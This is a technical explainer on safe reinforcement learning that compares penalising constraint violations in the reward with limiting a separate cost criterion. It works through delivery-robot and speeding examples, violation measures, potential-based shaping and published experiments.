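# Constraint violations in safe reinforcement learning: penalty in the reward or separate risk criterion

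## The problem and the terms needed to state it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning covers tasks in which the agent must also avoid certain outcomes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines it as learning to maximise the expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance or respect safety constraints during learning, deployment, or both. This definition does not specify how to represent the constraints. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, or leave the reward unchanged, record violations in a second quantity, and set a limit on that quantity.

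Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, illustrate the choice with a chemical plant. The controller's return is the plant's yield, but if temperature or pressure passes some threshold, the plant may explode and people may die. To include explosions in the return, somebody has to decide how many tonnes of product offset one explosion, which Geibel and Wysotzki found "inappropriate" where human lives are at stake. They also objected that although a large negative reward for exploding will generally teach the controller to avoid explosions, the designer still does not know how probable an explosion is. An operator who must keep that probability below, say, one in ten thousand wants to set that limit directly, which a penalty in tonnes does not allow. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore capped the probability and maximised the yield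 under the cap.

The moral part of their objection is weaker than it looks. They grant that a controller cannot, in general, avoid dangerous states completely. So an operator who runs the plant slightly hotter to increase yield is already trading safety for yield, even if no one has written down the rate. The practical part of the objection does not depend on any view about putting a price on lives.

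### States, actions and returns

At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings (in the plant, the reactor's temperature, pressure and contents) and takes an action, such as opening a cooling valve. The surroundings then move to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that in the plant would be the amount of product made in that step. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. A policy can be fixed, so that the valve always opens at a certain temperature, or involve chance, so that it opens at that temperature nine times in ten.

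An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one batch of product. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, because the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return.

In symbols, the agent in state $s_t$ takes action $a_t$ with probability $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, where $\pi$ is the policy, and receives reward $r_t$. The return is

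$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

with $\gamma$ the discount factor; after the end of an episode all rewards are zero. The usual model behind these symbols is the Markov decision process, in which the chances of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action and not on the path that led there.

$R$ varies by chance from one episode to the next, even under a fixed policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises its average, the expected return $\mathbb{E}[R]$. Some authors, including García and Fernández, call this average the "return". Distinguishing the two is useful for safety because a policy can have an excellent average while a small share of its episodes ends in disaster.

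A violation measure, $C$, is a number that represents whether the agent breaks the constraint, how often, how badly, or with what probability. When the designer records violations at each step, separately from the reward, the signal $c_t$ is called the cost, and $C$ is often the sum of the costs over an episode.

### Two places to put the violation measure

The two designs look like this, with the penalty on the left and the limit on the right:

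$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R - K \cdot C] \qquad\qquad\qquad \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R]\ \ \text{subject to}\ \ f(C) \le d$$

On the left, $K$ is the penalty weight, the amount of return subtracted for each unit of violation. If $C$ is a sum of costs, discounted in the same way as the rewards, then subtracting $K \cdot C$ from the return is equivalent to subtracting $K c_t$ from the reward at every step. The penalty design therefore needs no new learning algorithm. An ordinary agent receives $r_t - K c_t$ as its reward and does not see $r_t$ and $c_t$ separately.

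On the right, the return contains nothing about safety. $C$ varies between episodes, and the function $f$ reduces it to one number, such as its average or the probability that it exceeds zero. That number is the separate criterion, and the limit $d$ is the highest value the designer allows.

The two approaches require different knowledge from the designer. In the plant, the penalty $K$ is in tonnes per explosion, while the limit $d$ could be in explosions per thousand batches. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated robot tasks for safety research, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. A designer who fixes the fine before training finds out the collision rate afterwards, and if trips pay well enough, the car may earn more by driving recklessly. A designer who works with a limit chooses an acceptable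 collision rate at the start, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that limit, so the designer need not guess the fine.

Notation varies from paper to paper. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the penalised reward as $r - \lambda c$ and the limit as $\alpha$. Geibel and Wysotzki call the limit $\omega$. Both designs are still in use. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a method with the reward $r - \beta' c$ and a fixed $\beta'$ among the alternatives to its own. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem as maximising expected return while keeping expected cost within a threshold $d$.

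That last problem, with expected costs under limits, is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It can include several costs, each with its own limit, so a car's collisions and speeding don't have to be measured on one scale. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed such constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements. They argued that task and safety specifications are distinct and that designers should write them separately. They answered the objection that a badly written cost function is as dangerous as a badly written reward by arguing that people can learn both kinds of function from human data, and by conjecturing that a cost for "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building.

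### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

Much of the literature calls putting the penalty in the reward "reward shaping", which is confusing because the term has two meanings that are incompatible in the case that matters here.

In the loose sense, reward shaping is any extra term that a designer adds to the reward. Tessler and colleagues use the term this way when they compare their algorithm with "reward shaping", meaning a penalty whose weight stays constant during training. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the heading "Safety Optimized Reward Shaping" for a rule that replaces the reward with a fixed negative number whenever the agent's next state is unsafe. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the CMDP as "deliberately different from reward shaping", again referring to penalties.

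In the strict sense, reward shaping covers only additions to the reward that leave the optimal policies unchanged. This usage goes back to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, in which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that additions built from differences of a state function have this property. Such additions are called potential-based shaping, and they are meant to speed up learning without changing what the agent ends up learning. Other additions may change it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. In a footnote to *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) note that the literature sometimes uses "reward shaping" for arbitrary changes to the reward, and they reserve the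 term for the potential-based kind.

A safety penalty is meant to change which policy is optimal. Suppose the policy with the highest yield runs the plant dangerously hot. A reward term that provably preserves the optimal policy would preserve that one, and the controller would learn it faster. An effective safety penalty is therefore shaping only in the loose sense, and proofs about potential-based shaping do not apply to it.

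Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, is unusually careful to distinguish the paper's reward term from potential-based shaping, which is designed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. The task is a simulated robot arm that reaches for a goal past two pillars, without observing how wide the pillars are or exactly where they stand at a given moment. Hao adds a term to the reward that grows more negative as the tip of the arm comes within 8 centimetres of a pillar. Because the name "potential field" invites confusion with potential-based shaping, Hao calls the term a "reward augmentation" and states that it changes the optimal policy by construction. The policy did change, as intended. With the term, the arm kept a minimum clearance of 47.9 millimetres, against 9.6 without it, and its path was about 19% longer.

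*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful applications of reinforcement learning to robots have relied on simple, direct reward terms that do not preserve the optimal policy.

### Three routes for a delivery robot

A small invented example shows how the two designs differ. A robot delivers parcels, and each delivery is one episode. At the start, the robot picks one of three routes. A shorter route earns more reward because the parcel arrives sooner, but it takes the robot through busier places.

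| Route | Reward | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 6 | 0 |
| Middle | 8 | 0.02 |
| Short | 10 | 0.10 |

The robot earns the reward in the table whether or not it hits something. Collisions are recorded only in $C$, which is 1 for a delivery with a collision and 0 otherwise. There is no discounting. A robot that maximises only its expected return takes the short route and collides in one delivery out of ten.

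Tessler and colleagues built the same conflict into one of their test problems, in which a simulated Mars rover has to cross a grid to reach a goal. The episode ends if the rover crashes into a rock, and shorter paths have more rocks. The designer sets the highest acceptable probability of a crash, and lowering that limit forces the rover to take a safer route.

The delivery robot's designer must decide either how many units of reward to subtract for each collision, if using a penalty, or how many collisions to tolerate per hundred deliveries, if using a limit. Which route will the robot take under each choice, and does every limit have a penalty weight that leads to the same route?

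### Safe after training, or safe during it

The table lists the collision probabilities, but a learning robot doesn't know them at first and has to estimate them by driving. Suppose it tries each route 100 times and then always takes the long one. Under this final policy it never collides, but before settling on it the robot has an average of 12 collisions, 2 on the middle route and 10 on the short one.

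Whether this robot counts as safe depends on whether the designer wanted a safe final policy or safe behaviour while the agent is still learning. Both aims are called safe reinforcement learning, and the definition by García and Fernández covers both. The 12 collisions waste only computing time in a simulator, but on a real street they can do harm. OpenAI's announcement describes a factory robot learning to assemble widgets with people working nearby, which might begin by flailing at random because it has not yet learned what to do.

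Ray and colleagues therefore recommend three measurements for any algorithm of this kind: how well the final policy does the task, whether it meets the limits, and the average cost over all of training. Without the third, a robot that learned the long route after 12 collisions would score the same as one that learned it after none.

Neither formula covers the second aim, staying safe throughout training, because both rank policies without accounting for the ones an agent tries while learning. Ray and colleagues criticise fixed penalties because a designer cannot check before training which penalty weight corresponds to the desired safety level, and because even a weight that eventually leads to a safe policy does not ensure safety during training. They say that constraints resolve both problems, but concede that the CMDP framework alone does not describe how to keep an agent within its limits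 while it explores. Solving the second problem therefore depends on the algorithm used, not on the decision to keep cost and reward separate.

Some methods make learning safer without changing either formula. Half of García and Fernández's classification covers methods that change how the agent explores, for example by starting it from a teacher's demonstrations. The winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition began with copies of error-free teacher policies, although the organisers scored only performance after learning. A term in the reward can also help during training. Hao counted collisions during training separately from the behaviour of the finished policy. With the proximity term, the median number of training steps before collisions stopped was at most an eighth of the number without it. That result comes from one simulated reaching task, and Hao did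 not run any method with a separate cost limit for comparison.

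## Ways to measure a violation

The delivery robot's violation measure was 1 for a delivery with a collision and 0 otherwise. Many constraints allow finer distinctions. A car can exceed a speed limit by 1 km/h or by 40, for a second or an hour, and its designer has to decide which of these differences matter before setting a penalty weight or a limit on the violation measure.

### Two drives over the speed limit

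For example, a car may go at most 50 km/h, and a recorder stores its speed $v_t$ once a second. The car's excess speed is $g_t = v_t - 50$, which is negative below 50. The 50 km/h is part of the rule, not the limit $d$ on a separate criterion. In drive A the recorder stores 48, 53, 54, 55 and 49. In drive B it stores 45, 48, 60, 47 and 44.

| Measure | Formula | Drive A | Drive B |
|---|---|---|---|
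| Indicator of any violation | $\mathbf{1}\{\max_t g_t > 0\}$ | 1 | 1 |
| Count of violating steps | $\sum_t \mathbf{1}\{g_t > 0\}$ | 3 | 1 |
| Total excess | $\sum_t \max(0, g_t)$ | 12 | 10 |
| Largest excess | $\max_t \max(0, g_t)$ | 5 | 10 |

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The indicator is the same for both drives. Drive A is worse by count and by total excess, and drive B is worse by largest excess. If these drives were an agent's only options and earned equal reward, the agent would choose B under a penalty on the count and A under a penalty on the largest excess, whatever the penalty weight.

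The right measure depends on how the harm comes about. Exposure to a toxic gas adds up over time, so the total is a suitable measure, but a bridge fails at its peak load, so the largest excess is more suitable there. The count and the total are convenient because they are sums of per-step costs. To express the largest excess as such a sum, the designer has to record the highest excess so far and assign a cost only to increases (3, then 1, then 1 in drive A). The agent should then observe that record too, which is a form of state augmentation. Discounting distorts any of these sums. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation 20 steps into an episode counts about an eighth as much as one at the start, though it does no less harm.

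Without the cut-off at zero in the excess, the sum of $g_t$ is 9 for drive A but −6 for drive B, because four slow seconds outweigh the fast one. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, criticise constraints on an expected sum for allowing such offsets. They give each state $s$ a cost $c(s)$ and a threshold $\tau$, define the violation as $\max(0, c(s) - \tau)$, and add it up over every step of training. A CMDP can also avoid the offset if its designer uses the excess as the cost, but it will still permit occasional violations unless the limit is zero.

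### Violation probability and signed margins

The four measures in the table describe a single drive. The violation probability describes a policy:

$$p(\pi) = \Pr_{\pi}(g_t > 0 \text{ for at least one } t)$$

Suppose a policy produces drive A, which has three violating steps, in one episode out of ten and keeps to the speed limit in the rest. Its violation probability is 0.1 and its expected count of violating steps is 0.3. The expected count is never lower than the probability, since every violating episode has at least one violating step. A limit on the expected count therefore also limits the probability, though often more strictly than the designer intended.

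Computing the exact level of violation would require going through every possible trajectory, so *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) samples trajectories and derives bounds that hold with a stated confidence. Confirming that a violation is rare takes many samples. After $n$ independent episodes without a violation, one can be 95% confident that its probability is below roughly $3/n$, so the plant operator who wants fewer than one explosion in ten thousand batches would need about 30,000 batches without one. Some algorithms train a network to predict the probability of a violation from the current state. A designer who also cares about severity can use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over a stated worst fraction of episodes. Where no formula for the cost exists, as with harmful text,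 a trained model has to supply it.

Other rules concern the course of events, for example "never exceed 50 km/h, and slow to 45 at some point". Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". Its signed margin, also known as robustness, is positive when a drive meets the rule and negative when it breaks it, and its size is the distance from the borderline. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time and "eventually" the largest:

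$$\rho_{\text{always}} = \min_t\,(50 - v_t) \qquad\qquad \rho_{\text{eventually}} = \max_t\,(45 - v_t)$$

Drive A has margins of −5 and −3, so it breaks both parts of the rule. Drive B has margins of −10 and 1, so it breaks only the first part. Because the rule joins its parts with "and", the joint margin is the smaller of the two, which is −5 for drive A and −10 for drive B. The joint margin depends only on the worst part at its worst moment, so drive A's failure to slow down does not affect it. *SPoRt* (2025), a method for adapting a safe policy to a new task, connects this measure to the violation probability, the chance that a random episode has a margin below zero. The method derives an upper bound on that chance from many runs of the existing policy.

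*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a degree of satisfaction between 0 and 1 instead of a signed margin. Its quantitative reward monitor is a small state machine that stores running minima and maxima, so it can issue a reward at every step rather than only at the end of the episode. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the degree of "balanced" falls linearly from 1 for an upright pole to 0 at a tilt of about 12 degrees. Any larger tilt also gives 0, so the number does not distinguish a slight breach from a severe one. Safety rules are treated even more coarsely, because once the agent breaks one, the monitor issues a fixed value, zero or negative, for the rest of the episode and blocks the rewards from all other rules.

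Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors with Boolean ones, which reward only full satisfaction, using a task-completion score that the agents did not see. On Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, the graded version scored 94.8% and the Boolean one 4.8%. On three gridworlds that DeepMind designed to test safety, the gap was at most 1.6 percentage points, and on Frozen Lake, another small grid, the Boolean monitor did better, scoring 62.2% against 59.0%. They suggest that simple distance measures ignore obstacles in the grid and draw the agent into the wrong areas. A graded measure therefore has to reflect the actual route to success or danger in order to help.

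### Why a 0/1 cost makes the agent violate in order to learn

The indicator remains common because it requires only deciding which states are unsafe. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for two penalised baselines, which subtract 1 and 1000 respectively from the reward whenever the next state is outside the safe set.

A car that learns from an indicator receives a cost of 0 at any speed within the limit, whether 30 km/h or 49. If it never exceeds the limit, it learns to expect zero future cost everywhere, even at 80. It has to exceed the limit, usually many times, before it learns to predict the cost of speeding, because each violation gives information about only one action in one state. Only after these violations can it learn that earlier actions, such as accelerating at 48, lead to a cost.

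The excess improves on this above 50 km/h. A speed of 60 counts twice as much as 55, so the agent can learn that braking helps even while it is still over the limit. At 49, however, the excess is still zero. To warn the agent in advance, a measure has to vary among safe states too. The signed margin does, since it is 20 at 30 km/h and 1 at 49, and so did Hao's proximity term. But such measures also penalize the agent for close approaches that would not have led to a violation.

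A violation can already be unavoidable while every measure of it in the present state is still zero. A car doing 50 km/h ten metres from a wall has broken no rule, but it can no longer stop in time. Xiong and colleagues call a state potentially unsafe if every available action has some chance of leading to an unsafe state, or to another potentially unsafe one. Their algorithm finds these states by working backwards from the last step of the episode.

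They also show that an agent cannot avoid all violations without knowing its surroundings in advance. Under their algorithm, the total excess grows roughly with the square root of the number of training steps, and they prove that no algorithm can beat that rate in general. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a clear amount, the agent can identify them more easily, and the total stops growing with training time, apart from logarithmic factors.

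A more detailed measure of a violation does not always help. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) compares a constant penalty of −2 with one based on the violating state's distance from the nearest boundary of the rule, and the distance-based penalty performed better. Adding a "density" term, which should in theory have made the measure more accurate, made the results worse, apparently because the term's values dated from before learning started.

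### The violation metric of Marchesini and colleagues

Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, looked for a way for an agent to learn about unsafe states while visiting fewer of them. Their violation metric is the share of states near an unsafe one in which the current policy would choose the unsafe action. When a robot drives forward into a wall, the indicator is 1. The violation metric is 0.8 if the policy would also drive forward in 80% of similar situations, and 0.1 if it would do so in only 10%.

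A safety rule in this scheme consists of a region $R$ of states and a forbidden action $k$. With $|\cdot|$ for the size of a region,

$$\text{violation} = \frac{|\{s \in R : \text{the policy chooses } k \text{ in } s\}|}{|R|}$$

The robot in their main experiments has no map. It observes 11 laser distance readings and the distance and direction to its goal. One rule forbids driving forward when an obstacle is close in front. Its region contains every observation in which the middle laser reading, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 0.05. Two more rules forbid turning left or right towards a close obstacle.

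The idea of measuring this share came from Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who used it to evaluate trained networks. Their tool, ProVe, covers the whole region by mathematical analysis. That is far too slow to repeat throughout training, so Marchesini and colleagues estimate the share by sampling:

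1. Find the rules whose region contains the robot's current state. After an unsafe step, also create a rule from a small area around that state and the action the robot took.
2. Draw a fixed number of random states from the region of each of these rules.
3. Feed the states to the policy network, which gives every action a score, and subtract the forbidden action's score from all of them. If no difference is above zero, the policy would choose the forbidden action.
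4. Divide the number of such states by the number drawn, and subtract the result from the reward.

In the paper's example, the network gives three actions scores of 3, 1 and 2, and the first action is forbidden. The differences are 0, −2 and −1, so this state counts as a violation. The calculation uses only the network and needs no further driving, but the robot still has to enter a risky region to trigger it.

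To check the estimate, Marchesini and colleagues took ten networks from random points in training and computed the share for the three rules by formal verification and by sampling. Verification gave an average of 76.53%, and sampling with 100 states gave 76.00%, a relative error of 0.69%. With 10,000 states, the error fell to 0.47%. Verification took about 2 minutes 37 seconds on average and sampling about 0.053 seconds, so sampling was roughly 3,000 times faster. However, these errors are for averages. A single estimate from 100 random states has a standard error of about 4 percentage points when the true share is three quarters, so individual penalties during training are typically off by more than 0.69%.

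### The navigation experiment

A simulated Turtlebot3 robot earned reward for approaching and reaching goals in a 4-by-4-metre room. In the harder versions, it could drive through obstacles, and each contact produced a cost. A shortcut through an obstacle could therefore earn more reward while reducing safety.

All four methods built on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. Plain PPO ignored collisions. The second method subtracted a 0/1 collision penalty from the reward, and the third subtracted the violation metric. The fourth, Lagrangian PPO, kept collisions as a separate 0/1 cost and adjusted a penalty weight, the Lagrange multiplier, to hold the average cost to a limit. For a fair comparison, Marchesini and colleagues set that limit to the average cost reached with the 0/1 penalty. They trained each method ten times and tested the best policies in a larger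 room, new to the robot, with fixed and moving obstacles.

| Method | Mean success (goals reached) | Mean cost | Mean violation metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 10.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 |
| PPO with indicator penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 29.2 |
| PPO with violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 | 18.2 | 19.5 |

The two penalty methods use the same learning algorithm, and both put their measure in the reward. With the violation penalty, the agent reached more goals and incurred about 30% less cost than with the indicator penalty, which is good evidence for the richer measure. Some of the gain may come from the hand-written rules, since the indicator penalty had no comparable knowledge of what to avoid, but a test with a simulated drone suggests that they don't explain all of it. Rules for the drone were too hard to write by hand, so the method used only those it generated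 after unsafe steps, and the violation penalty still gave the best trade-off between reward and cost. In the navigation task, a simpler version with regions of one constant size also beat the indicator penalty.

The generated rules were necessary. With only the three hand-written rules, an unsafe state had fewer than one applicable rule on average, so some unsafe states had none.

Formal verification of the trained policies gave more mixed results. Marchesini and colleagues added up the violation over the three rules. With fixed obstacles, the sum was 1.11 for the violation penalty and 1.21 for both the indicator penalty and Lagrangian PPO. With moving obstacles, it was 0.31 for the violation penalty, 0.44 for the indicator penalty and 0.37 for Lagrangian PPO. But on the rule about obstacles in front, Lagrangian PPO had the lowest violation in both settings.

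The methods that reached 7.7 and 2.5 goals differ both in how they measure a violation and in whether that measure enters the reward or a separate cost, so the gap between them doesn't show that penalties work better than separate costs. Lagrangian PPO, which reached 2.5 goals, learned from the 0/1 cost, and no constrained method in the experiment received the violation metric. Comparing Lagrangian PPO with the indicator penalty isolates the effect of using a separate cost, because both learned from 0/1 collisions. Neither was clearly better, since the Lagrangian policies had a lower cost (18.2 against 25.5) but reached far fewer goals (2.5 against 6.4).

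Marchesini and colleagues did not combine the violation metric with a constrained method because such methods usually train a separate estimator of future cost, and the metric is hard to estimate. Its value changes whenever the policy changes, even for the same state and action. But PPO also estimates future reward, which includes the metric once the penalty is subtracted, so moving the metric into the reward does not obviously remove the difficulty. They also argue, citing Ng and colleagues, that a penalty can preserve the optimal policy of the original task. They exempt navigation in a footnote, since safe policies there avoid obstacles, so the argument does not cover their main experiment.

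### Later uses of the metric

The same group later tried to remove the dependence on hand-written rules. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) collects the rules during training. *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) adds probabilistic guarantees for the sampled estimate and keeps the estimate as a penalty. An overview, *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025), compares the approach with a fixed collision penalty, Lagrangian PPO and two other methods, and reports better safety and faster learning for the group's approach. Again, only the group's own method used the violation value.

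The metric can also be used only to test policies after training. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained some navigation policies with a small penalty in the reward and others with a Lagrangian method, using 0/1 costs for both. They then used verification to measure the share of each of three collision-prone areas that would lead a policy to collide. Neither design was safer in all three areas. The shares were 0.012%, 0.017% and 0.59% for PPO with the penalty, and 0.013%, 0.05% and 0.1% for Lagrangian PPO.

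Their own method starts some training episodes from areas around past violations. It changes neither the measure nor its place. The method lowered all six of those shares. In two tasks with speed limits for simulated running robots, it cut the fraction of training steps in which Lagrangian PPO broke its constraint from 57% to 4% in one task and from 33% to zero in the other. In a power-network task, the fraction rose from 44% to 59%.

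Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the measurement to policies with memory, whose choices depend on what they observed earlier. Random samples of the memory's contents inevitably include histories that could never occur, which makes the measured share of violations inaccurate. They therefore train a classifier to recognise feasible histories and count violations only among those. The 2023 laser readings seem to have a similar problem. A random draw from the region for "obstacle in front" sets the other ten readings independently, but neighbouring beams often hit the same wall, so part of the penalty may have been for rooms that could not exist.

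## Putting the measure into the reward

The simplest way to put a violation measure into the reward is to subtract it. For the delivery robot, $C$ is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the collision probability. A penalty weight $K$ then gives the three routes these values:

| Route | Reward minus expected penalty | K = 10 | K = 50 | K = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
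| Middle | 8 − 0.02K | 7.8 | 7 | 5 |
| Short | 10 − 0.10K | 9 | 5 | −5 |

The short and middle routes tie when $10 - 0.10K = 8 - 0.02K$, at $K = 25$. The middle and long routes tie at $K = 100$. The robot therefore takes the short route for weights below 25, the middle route between 25 and 100, and the long route above 100.

Each threshold is the amount of reward given up per collision avoided. Switching from the short route to the middle one gives up 2 units of reward and avoids 0.08 collisions per delivery, which is 25 units per collision avoided. Switching from the middle route to the long one also gives up 2 units but avoids only 0.02 collisions per delivery, which is 100 units per collision avoided.

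The robot's behaviour changes in jumps. Raising the weight from 24 to 26 cuts collisions from ten per hundred deliveries to two, while raising it from 30 to 90 has no effect. A designer who trains at 30, finds two collisions per hundred too many and doubles the weight will get the same behaviour, and won't learn from this that the next jump is at 100. Tasks with continuous controls allow far more than three policies, so the jumps there are usually smaller. Designers can calculate a sufficient weight from bounds on the rewards and risks, but this designer doesn't know the risks before the robot has driven the routes.

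Penalties are easier to set when obeying the rule does not reduce the reward. *RLVP* (2026) trained language-model agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks, with rules such as checking a precondition before acting and not repeating a request that was just refused. Breaking these rules did not affect whether the agent completed the task. Agents rewarded only for the outcome learned the tasks but broke the rules. Adding a penalty brought violations close to zero, and task success stayed high. Agents gave up almost no reward by complying, so the exchange rate between reward and violations was near zero, and in principle even a small weight would be enough.

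### Violation measures as potentials

Potential-based shaping also adds a term to the reward, but one that leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Let $\Phi$ be a function, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state. On each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, the designer adds a difference of potentials to the reward:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The core of the proof by Ng and colleagues is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over the first $T$ steps, the additions contribute

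$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each step adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ and the next step subtracts the same amount. If $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

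Drive A from the speeding example shows how this affects a safety measure. Its excess speeds were 0, 3, 4, 5 and 0 km/h. If the potential is minus the excess and there is no discounting, the additions to the reward are −3, −1, −1 and +5. They sum to zero because the +5 for slowing down at the end cancels the earlier deductions for speeding up. A penalty on the total excess, with a weight of 1, would have reduced the total reward by 12.

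Shaping can't make the delivery robot choose a safer route either. A potential that rates busy streets as bad shifts the values of all three routes by the same amount, so the short route still leads by 2. But the potential can warn the robot when it turns into a busy street, long before it has had enough collisions to estimate the risk. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* considers learners that store a Q-value, an estimate of future return, for each action in each state. It shows that such a learner makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping rewards or starts with Q-values based on the potential. The potential therefore works like an initial guess that later experience corrects, though it may prevent some violations during training.

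The guarantee also requires the potential at the end of an episode, $\Phi(s_T)$, to be zero. A nonzero value can change the optimal policy even if it is the same for every ending, because the factor $\gamma^T$ gives it more weight in shorter episodes. If a crash ends the episode in a state with a potential of −10, the sum keeps the term $-10\gamma^T$, which is an ordinary crash penalty. The policy may then become safer, but only because the addition no longer meets the theorem's conditions.

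Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling it by a positive factor, can make a worse policy optimal in some problem unless the designer knows more about the problem. They traced some well-known "bugs" to such changes. In one case, a simulated bicycle earned reward for progress towards its goal, and the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever. With a potential, riding away from the goal would have cancelled the reward for riding towards it.

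Reward shaping and safety constraints can be combined if they are kept separate. In *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Berducci and Grosu (2022) used a cart that balances a pole and has to pass under a hanging obstacle. The pole must tilt enough to clear the obstacle without falling. They built the shaping potential only from the target (reaching the goal) and comfort (keeping the pole nearly upright), and recorded safety violations as a separate 0/1 cost. The shaping shifts all returns equally and doesn't change the costs, so the same policies stay within the limits and the best of them is unchanged.

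### Multiplying the reward by the chance of staying safe

Multiplication needs no penalty weight at first sight. Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, argue that rewards earned through unsafe behaviour should not count, and replace the reward with

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a)\cdot Q^c(s,a)$$

where $Q^c(s,a)$ is the estimated probability that an episode stays safe after action $a$ in state $s$. A trained network, the safety critic, supplies the estimate. It can start out pessimistic and treat every state as unsafe until experience shows otherwise, which makes the agent more cautious early in training. An episode counts as safe if its total cost stays below a maximum, so Mhamed and Gu add the cost so far to the agent's observations. Without it, an agent that may spend five steps in a costly state could not tell when the five steps were up.

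For the delivery robot, the short route is now worth 10 × 0.90 = 9, the middle route 8 × 0.98 = 7.84 and the long route 6, so the robot still takes the short route. Multiplying a reward of 10 by 0.90 is the same as subtracting a penalty of 10 with probability 0.10. The method therefore still has a penalty weight, equal to the route's reward. For the short route that weight is 10, well below the threshold of 25.

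Mhamed and Gu found the same weakness in an example of their own. One action breaks the constraint half the time and the other never does, but the risky action has a much higher reward. Its advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average, falls from 90 to 40 after the multiplication but stays positive, so training makes the risky action more likely. To fix this, they raise the probability to a power $k$. As $k$ grows without bound, only actions that are certain to be safe keep any reward. For the delivery robot, the middle route becomes best at a $k$ of about 2.6 and the long route at about 14.2. The designer has to choose $k$, just as they would have had to choose $K$, and in a task where every action carries some risk, a very large $k$ removes almost all the reward.

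The method also assumes that rewards are never negative. Otherwise a low chance of safety makes a loss smaller, and a reward of −5 becomes −0.5 when the chance is 0.1. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* therefore multiplies positive rewards by $1 - \lambda q$ and negative rewards by $\lambda q$, where $q$ is the estimated chance of failure (discounted, so that distant failures count less) and $\lambda$ is a weight. Losses now grow with danger. But when the agent is safe and $q$ is close to zero, multiplying by $\lambda q$ nearly erases the negative rewards, so a robot in open space is barely penalized for wasting fuel.

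### Penalising a safety filter's corrections

A safety filter is a program between the agent and the robot. It checks each proposed action against a model of the robot's motion, and if the action would lead to a violation now or later, it applies the closest safe action instead. The size of the correction can serve as the violation measure. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, subtract it from the reward:

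$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2$$

The size of the correction indicates how unsafe the proposed action was. The correction also comes before any violation, whereas the excess over the limit is still zero when a car does 49 in a 50 zone.

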